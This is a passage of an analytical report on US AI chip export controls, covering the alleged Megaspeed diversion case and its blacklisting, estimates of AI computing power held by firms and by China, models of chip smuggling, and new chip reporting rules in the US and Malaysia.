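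Invoices alone would not prove a lawful resale. According to press reports, servers sold to Aperia, another Singapore company, ended up at Shanghai Longteng in China. If the reports are accurate, an invoice naming a Singapore buyer did not show the servers' final location. The reports would not establish who moved the servers, or that their processors were among Megaspeed's 50,000.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in finding the chips, so the large shortfall in its count is more credible. The count is weaker evidence that all 86,000 catalogued processors were real, because Nvidia may have only read the machines' labels without switching them on.

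Electricity records could test some of the innocent explanations. At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, 50,000 processors at an unvisited site would need about 75 megawatts. An electricity company would know about a customer that size, or about several smaller ones under the names of Megaspeed's affiliates. Servers in storage would use no power, but at eight processors each, 6,250 servers would take up a lot of warehouse space.

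An inspector could also have detected a gap of this size in an afternoon. The sellers have the serial numbers of the servers they shipped. If 37 per cent of those servers were not at the declared sites, an inspector who asked to see seven chosen at random from the sellers' list would have had only about a 4 per cent chance (0.63⁷) of finding them all. The sample has to come from that list because the racks contain only the servers that are present. The operator could then explain each absence, and the inspector could check the explanation.

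Megaspeed may eventually produce such a list itself. It said on 12 November 2026 that an American law firm would review its export compliance and carry out a full inventory of its graphics processors. Megaspeed is the law firm's client, so an announcement that every chip was in place would prove little. The inventory would be much more convincing if the law firm gave BIS the serial numbers to compare with the records of Nvidia and server makers such as Aivres.

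### Alibaba as a customer

Alibaba is the best-documented user of Megaspeed's computing power, though reports mention other Chinese customers. It rents through Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary that prepaid billions of dollars to Megaspeed and other companies. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*, reports that Apex procures computing capacity for Alibaba in South-East Asia.

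Apex is easier to trace than Megaspeed, and a supplier could have found the Chinese company behind it without an investigator. Apex was formed in July 2023 and is registered at a Singapore building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. Its immediate parent is a Cayman Islands company and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

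The newspaper also found an agreement dated 18 June 2024 in which Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged "specified" computer and network equipment to Apex as security. Creditors normally want to know exactly what they could seize, so the agreement may have come with a list of machines that investigators could compare with the import records. Investigators could also ask what would happen if Speedmatrix defaulted, since Apex would probably need an American licence to take possession of restricted chips, even if they stayed in Malaysia.

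Megaspeed was not smuggling when it rented computing power to Alibaba. Hindustan Times notes that Washington allowed such deals for years. Nvidia had reportedly brought the two companies together, and the Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner.

Some of these rentals may still have been unlawful under BIS's later reading of its 2023 rule, depending on how much of each site Alibaba used. Published accounts say only that it rented "much" of the equipment. The test in the November 2026 rule on remote access is easier to apply. Even if all 86,000 catalogued processors were only as powerful as H100s, renting less than 1 per cent of them to Alibaba would exceed the rule's threshold, if they were on linked sites.

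Alibaba's rentals are weak evidence that the chips missing from the count were diverted to China, because Alibaba could already use the chips it rented in Malaysia. But other buyers in China, such as military institutes, might have wanted the machines on their own premises.

### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

The Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026, which Commerce posted the next day. Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

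Starting with Nvidia made sense because it is an American company and easier to compel than a Singapore cloud provider. The investigators needed information about indirect sales because Megaspeed bought servers from companies such as Aivres, so Nvidia's invoices might not show the final buyer.

In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not give Nvidia's reasons for the ban or specify which regulations or goods the investigation concerns.

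Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, adds that McGuire asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix. Both points are plausible. A supplier's no-sell list binds the supplier, but a server maker or reseller may already have the chips in stock. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, but some of those servers may have been ordered earlier and arrived late, so the total doesn't prove that Megaspeed placed new orders after June.

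Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have bound other sellers too, but BIS did not do so until 17 months after the site check. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that Commerce "has the pen". The joint statement three days later did not explain the delay.

Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason is weak here because agents had already visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. A general halt in new listings may explain part of the delay, since Commerce had last added anyone to the list in October 2025, according to The Business Times. But BIS was still adding companies in September and October, after the site check, so a halt does not explain why it left out Megaspeed that summer and autumn.

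Members of Congress suspect that Nvidia played a part in delaying the listing. In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, contacted the Commerce investigators after they had declined a meeting. He said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak with them. RedState, citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department. Nvidia is known to have sought access to the investigators, but not to have delayed the listing.

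The case became a public scandal in November 2026 because of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls "groundless". MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that officials disagreed about the evidence and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The relationship gave officials a reason to ask what Nvidia knew about its customer, but it does not show where any chips went.

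Singapore's investigators held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments. Two sources told reporters that Washington's cooperation was limited. The Singapore government said on 16 November that the two sides had agreed to continue consultations. Each side may need the other's help, because Singapore can question the buyer and the United States may hold the records needed to trace the servers.

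### The seven companies on the list

BIS filed the Entity List rule on 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* lists the entities in the rule and their countries.

| Company | Country in the rule | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | Main company |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
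| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

Malaysia disputes one of these entries, PT Megaspeed International. Its trade ministry recognises only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, so the company may be registered in Indonesia and have an address in Malaysia. An exporter should not treat an order from a PT Megaspeed International in Jakarta as safe just because the rule lists the name under Malaysia.

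The rule requires a licence to send any of the seven companies an item subject to US export regulations, whether by export, re-export or transfer within a country. BIS will normally refuse applications. Shipments already on their way may continue if they arrive within 30 days.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defence, Energy and Treasury departments made the decision, citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This is a much lower standard than prosecutors would have to meet in court, and the committee could apply it to a company that had not yet diverted anything. The rule does not specify which chips were at issue or who was supposed to receive them.

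Alibaba promised to "seek all legal avenues" against the listing of Apex. It denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips, but this does not rule out having rented many of them. Megaspeed says it complies with American and local law.

### Chips made outside the United States

The day after the filing, the main dispute was whether the listing covered the goods Megaspeed was best known for buying. The Entity List restricts items "subject to" American export regulations. A server shipped from California is subject to them automatically. But TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, and a factory there can build them into servers and send them to Malaysia without the chips ever entering the United States.

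The US government claims authority over many foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology, software or equipment. It controls them through several foreign direct product rules, each of which covers different goods, destinations or buyers.

When BIS marks a company's entry on the Entity List with "Footnote 4", the listing also covers a broad range of foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS used this footnote in its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), published that September, but did not attach it to any of the seven companies in the Megaspeed rule.

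McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues that the missing footnote leaves Megaspeed free to buy chips made in Taiwan. A post on X that appears to be his, reproduced in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), claims that the listing has "ZERO effect". He suggests that BIS may have left out the footnote either by mistake or deliberately, to limit the restrictions.

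BIS rejects this. Its spokesperson Thomas Wackman says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made (Pereira, 2026, *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*). A Commerce official added that existing rules already gave BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad.

The official was probably referring to a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, section 734.9(h) of the export regulations. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that this rule applies worldwide and that BIS kept that scope in its amendments of 19 November. A B200 made in Taiwan is therefore subject to American regulations regardless of the Entity List. Megaspeed's listing then applies, so a seller needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse.

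BIS has the stronger argument for the most powerful chips. The listing also goes further than the licence requirement that took effect four days earlier for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Under that requirement, BIS can approve sales case by case, whereas it presumes denial for applications to supply Megaspeed. The listing applies to the company outside those five countries too.

McGuire's objection is stronger for less powerful equipment. Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made graphics processors, networking chips and other data-centre hardware that the advanced-computing rule does not cover. It could use this hardware to repair or extend existing clusters, but not to replace Nvidia's best chips. Footnote 4 would probably have covered more of this equipment, and BIS has not explained why it left the footnote out.

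The listing does not shut down Megaspeed's existing servers, but Malaysia's response could affect them. On 24 November the trade ministry said it would advise all data-centre operators in the country not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies. Losing data-centre space would affect Megaspeed sooner than losing access to new chips, because its servers need space and electricity every day.

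## Estimating how much computing power each actor holds

The 50,000 processors missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed would come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which assumes that most of them were newer and faster than the H100. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power that Chinese companies had bought lawfully or made at home by the end of 2025, but only about half a per cent of the world total. Such comparisons rest on estimates, because nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, and the estimates are much more reliable for American cloud companies than for China.

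### Subtracting the known holders

Researchers start with all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract the ones they can trace to known owners. The remainder belongs to owners they have not identified. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how total sales are estimated for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and press coverage. By spring 2026, the estimate for chips sold through the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses.

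Most of this computing power belongs to the five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The table gives rough quantities for that share and others. The ranges in brackets have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, according to the model.

| Holder at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
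|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 million | Nvidia's revenue by type of customer, analysts' estimates, capital spending, output of Google's and Amazon's own chips |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.1 million | Sales of chips designed for China, estimates of Huawei's output |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 852,000 (811,000–866,000) | Chip counts and power capacity in the company's disclosures |
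| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | Capacity of its two data centres around Memphis |
| Buyers of chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Criminal cases and press investigations |
| Everybody else | 2.6 million | What is left |

Google is the largest single owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chips it designed itself account for almost 4 million of these (3.1 to 4.5 million), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

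The last row of the table is the remainder, which includes dozens of neoclouds, companies such as Tesla, and national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". Any mistake in the rows above also affects it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the researchers found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the remainder. This had inflated both the remainder and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China. Researchers therefore can't find smuggled chips by looking for a surplus in the remainder, and have to estimate their number from other evidence.

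### Where the owners' figures come from

Nvidia does not publish what each hyperscaler buys, but it has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that half by starting with analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11 per cent. The researchers then compare the purchases these shares imply with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's spending even as Meta was building AI data centres faster than ever. The researchers found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

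They also have to turn shares of revenue into shares of chips, because the biggest customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers buy a fraction *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

With half the market and a 10 per cent discount, the correction factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares.

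CoreWeave discloses much more. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the server and the network. In 2025 it reported only power capacity, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the 490 megawatts added, allowing for the higher consumption of newer models. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that such a fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in rent that year, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Few private companies publish enough for anyone to make the same estimate for them.

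The intervals come from Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting interval reflects only the uncertainties the researchers included, so it did not account for their failure to subtract Oracle's chips.

"Owner" is also a loose term. Outside investors own part of xAI's second data centre, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI for simplicity. The figures count chips sold, including some not yet in use, because Nvidia often records a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, weeks or months before anyone switches them on.

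The totals also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the world's stock would be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

### From alleged cases to a smuggling total

In April 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the chips that physically entered China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US controls. The median was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, these chips would provide about 3 per cent of the world's computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, they would provide more than half of China's.

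The estimate blends two models. The diversion model starts with cases outside China in which chips allegedly left the lawful supply chain. The researchers listed a dozen such cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts they knew had failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro's alleged front company accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two disputed cases.

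The model then makes two kinds of correction. It reduces the alleged total, because some accusations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived, and in the Megaspeed case anything from none of the missing processors to all 50,000. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that investigators or journalists have found:

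smuggled total = alleged total × share that was real and reached China ÷ detection rate.

### Why the detection rate matters most

The following calculation applies three detection rates to the same allegations. The second column counts all 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. The third uses the middle of the assumed range for each of the two big cases (about 106,000 and 56,000), adds 30,000 for the other cases, and applies the 80 per cent accuracy rate, which reduces the total to 153,000. The last column shows how many schemes the size of the Supermicro case, about 85,000 after these discounts, would make up the undetected part.

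| Detection rate | Total, allegations at face value | Total, after discounts | Undetected schemes the size of Supermicro's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million | 16 |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 | 5 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 | Less than half of one |

The full diversion model gives a median of about 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in this rough version gives almost the same interval. Lowering that rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the result by eight, while discounting the allegations roughly halves it.

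Nobody has measured the detection rate. The researchers based their median estimate of 25 per cent partly on studies in which about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud came to light. They expect chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades, such as drugs, because catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments. This is sensible, but the analogy with fraud is loose because auditors and tax officials can demand records from suspects, whereas American investigators have little access to the Chinese buyers. On the other hand, reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers there advertise more openly than most criminals would.

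The last column gives another way to judge the detection rate. A rate of 10 per cent would mean that nobody had noticed the equivalent of sixteen more schemes the size of Supermicro's. This seems unlikely if every scheme were that large, since each would have needed billions of dollars and a credible buyer, but thousands of small shipments would be easier to miss. A rate of 80 per cent would leave hardly anything to find, yet the listed cases do not include the servers over which prosecutors charged Greg Lui in October 2026. Those were worth more than $300 million, perhaps 8,500 H100s.

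Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. Its main text gives 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, and its conclusion repeats the 80 per cent figure. A footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5. The choice of upper bound affects only the low end of the estimate calculated above, which would be 255,000 at 60 per cent detection instead of 191,000 at 80 per cent.

### Counting the sellers in China

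The resale model starts with sellers inside China and multiplies their number by the number of chips each one sells, using evidence from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. The model assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 in 2025, because fewer reports counted sellers that year.

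Sales per seller are harder to estimate. The model uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit from April to July 2025, when the US ban on the H20 drove Chinese buyers to the black market. The Financial Times reported during that period that one seller, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

A rough calculation for 2024 might use 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, both near the geometric mean of their ranges, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a journalist could find, and that buyers arrange the rest privately. Dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000 chips.

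The simulation also needs an assumption about how closely the sellers' sales move together. If each seller's sales varied independently, high and low guesses would cancel out over 75 sellers and the total would look far too certain. If all of them had the same sales, one unusually high guess would apply to the whole market. The researchers compromised by giving the whole market good and bad years and letting individual sellers differ within them.

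For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Unlike the diversion model, it may count chips that a shop advertises but doesn't have, and it may count the same chip twice when brokers sell to each other.

### Averaging the two models

The researchers combine the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000, which is closer to resale's 700,000 than to diversion's 530,000 despite the weighting, because both models occasionally produce very large totals. If one model draws 500,000 and the other 2 million, the simple average is 1.25 million, and no draw can be low enough to balance that, since smuggling cannot fall below zero.

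Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either model alone. This would be justified if the models' errors were unrelated, because one would often be too high when the other was too low. But the models share some evidence. Five of the listed cases appear in both, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Drawing each sample at random from one model or the other, instead of averaging them, would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

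For the same reason, Epoch AI is too confident in calling it "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100-equivalents. The diversion model rests on the better-documented evidence, and a rough calculation from its median and interval gives about a one-in-five chance that the true total is below 300,000.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from ChinaTalk. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, probably enough to significantly undermine the US controls. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria accepted that figure and ran his own simulation for 2025.

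| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The two figures for CNAS's estimate differ because CNAS counted chips, not computing power. About a third of the chips were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power, so Epoch AI converts the estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all of the chips were H100s or H200s and counted each as one H100-equivalent. With Epoch AI's lower figure, ChinaTalk's two-year total would be about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

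Most of the remaining gap comes from the figures for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips that year, compared with ChinaTalk's 216,000, and assumes that the chips were more powerful on average. The larger number of chips explains a little over half of that year's difference, and the more powerful mix explains the rest. Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the chips were B200s or B300s. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market, and the Supermicro indictment also covers B200s, so the assumption of a more powerful mix has better support.

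The estimates are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on CNAS's work, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's result for one of its two years. All the estimates depend on the same few press investigations. The Supermicro indictment alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap was all AI servers at the prices used earlier, it would be roughly 90,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the model. That would be a substantial part of the estimated total, all of it through one country. Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Customs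 officers usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the last destination known when they leave. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Hong Kong dealer who later resells it in China, the server can therefore count as a Chinese import from Malaysia but not as a Malaysian export to China.

### China by location, by ownership and by use

These smuggling estimates all exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A total for China therefore depends on whether it counts the chips in the country, the chips Chinese companies own or the computing power they can use. The table uses Epoch AI's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for everything else.

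| H100-equivalents, around the end of 2025 | By location | By ownership | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully from foreign makers | 460,000 | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 904,000 | 904,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 660,000 | 660,000 |
| Installed abroad and used from China | Not counted | | 1,026,000 |
| Total | About 2 million | At least 2 million | About 3 million |

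China has about 10 per cent of the world's computing power by location and 15 per cent by use. ChinaTalk's own total by use is slightly lower, at 2.8 million (interval 1.8 to 4.8 million), because it assumes less smuggling. The total for domestic chips is higher than Epoch AI's because it includes Huawei's competitors, such as Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon.

The blank is for chips abroad that Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk's figure for remote use combines clusters that Chinese companies built in other countries with machines they only rent. If Chinese companies owned all the clusters and machines in that figure, the total by ownership would also be 3 million. None of these figures estimates the computing power that foreign companies use inside China, which belongs under location but not under Chinese use. It is probably small.

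Remote use is the least certain entry in the table, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria assigned a range to each known project, the largest of which is a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and then multiplied the result to allow for unreported projects. That multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in the smuggling model, and there is just as little evidence for it.

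In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) instead estimated a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, the total of the rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and removed chips belonging to China or to companies that do not rent them out, then those already serving the leading American AI developers. After some further sorting, about 9 million remained. Chinese customers could conceivably rent that much, but King thinks the true figure is probably nearer the lower limit.

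It would be wrong to discount the million rented chips because of the delay in communicating with them. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs for this reason, but the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes little difference to an engineer in Shenzhen. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models in South-East Asia already.

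In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino checked the total by estimating how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished, which makes the match more impressive. However, Corvino calls his method less precise than counting chips and accepts that both estimates may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

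An official Chinese figure is lower than the table's 2 million H100s by location. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the speech meant 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics of this kind usually do, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s. If it meant 8-bit operations, it equals about 800,000.

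The distinction between owning and using chips also matters for American companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as xAI owned at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so it would hardly appear in a count based on ownership. Epoch AI now publishes estimates of use for five leading American developers, but not for Chinese ones.

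### What a definition can move

China's total depends more on the unit of measurement than on whether CNAS's or Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is used. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies lawfully bought almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria writes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its memory. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's lawful purchases would rise from 460,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Other countries' totals would also change, since newer American chips have more memory too. Huawei's chips may count for less if they fall short of their specifications in practice.

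The way Nvidia assigns sales to countries can greatly change its total for China, even when nobody disputes the sales themselves. Its switch from billing addresses to headquarters, described earlier, reportedly added $7.9 billion to its 2024 sales to China. If all that money was for AI chips, it would represent about 96,000 H100-equivalents at H20 prices, or 316,000 at H100 prices. The higher figure exceeds the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. No chips moved because of the switch, and the new total does not show whether they were in China, since a Chinese company that paid through a Singapore office might have installed its servers in either country.

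Passages that Epoch AI quotes from Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 confirm that the company now classifies customers by headquarters. The passages do not give the Chinese figure, but they show how the new method treats server makers. About 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which build servers for others. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre part of this revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24 per cent, or just under 5 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, was for end customers elsewhere, including Taiwan.

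Nvidia says it estimates these indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. A buyer who lies on the purchase order will therefore distort the estimate. A front company with its billing address and head office in Thailand counts as Thai under both methods, even if its servers go to China.

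## What reporting and enforcement add

Researchers have to guess how many chips are smuggled or rented, partly because few companies have ever had to report them. A government can require such reports, or it can demand records from companies it suspects. Most current and planned reporting rules cover where chips go and who buys them, but few cover who uses them.

### Monthly reports to BIS

American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries only if somebody reports the shipments to BIS every month. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that section 743.10 of the US export regulations makes the exporter responsible for reporting. Morrison Foerster adds that companies that re-export the chips or transfer them within a country are responsible too. A Malaysian reseller that delivers servers to an American cloud company in Johor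 may therefore also have to file a report.

According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. It also gives the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, so exporters had to report a shipment made on Monday 30 November by the next day.

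BIS learns from these reports where the chips were supposed to go and who owns the recipient, but less about who uses them. An American cloud company can change its tenants long after the exporter has reported the delivery. The reports also identify products by model, not by serial number, so BIS can't tell from them alone whether two reports refer to the same servers.

Suppliers that rely on the exclusion for recommender systems file a different report. According to Katten, it covers the customer, the total computing power provided and the supplier's checks. BIS therefore learns directly who is using the chips, though the customer could switch to a different workload the next day.

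Both duties are a considerable change from an older reporting requirement in the same part of the regulations. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in April 2026, the older requirement covered only goods on a list of sensitive items. Exporters did not have to report sales to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

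### Malaysia's permits and its disclosure plan

In March 2025 Malaysia's then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Reportedly Pushing Malaysia to Watch for Illegal Exports of US Chips* (2025). Malaysia introduced a permit rule on 14 July, which its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry explains in *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*. A company must notify the ministry at least 30 days before it exports advanced AI chips from Malaysia or moves them through the country, including through free-trade zones. Officials then decide whether the company needs a permit.

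The company fills in the chip model, the quantity, the route, the carrier and the end user's name and address. It also declares whether the end user is a military body and whether the country of origin has authorised the re-export. The form has no space for serial numbers.

Malaysia's July 2025 reporting rule makes it harder for a transit country to ignore evidence of smuggling. Prosecutors allege that one of Greg Lui's associates told a Malaysian official by email that 27 servers had gone on to China. The rule requires anyone sending such servers onward to declare the destination in advance, so someone who wants to hide it must either lie or break Malaysian law by staying silent.

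But the permit rule covers chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, not chips that arrive to stay. The current minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Without a record of arrivals, officials can't easily notice that chips are missing.

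Malaysia now plans to collect that information. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations* (2026) reports that companies planning data centres would have to disclose their operators, their locations and the number of GPUs they bring in. Operators would also report their electricity use. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, so the declarations would not show Malaysia's total computing power. They would omit Chinese-made chips, for example, unless US controls also covered them.

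Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that the electricity figures will be a poor substitute for physical audits, because chips vary in how much power they draw. Planned capacity is even less informative. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. That would run nearly 16 million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, or most of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But only 55 of the 117 were operating in November, and many of their machines are not AI servers.

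Johari said that operators will have to pay for electricity they reserve but do not use, which may make the capacity figures more useful. A company that reserves 100 megawatts for a data centre it never intends to fill would then have to explain a large bill to its backers.

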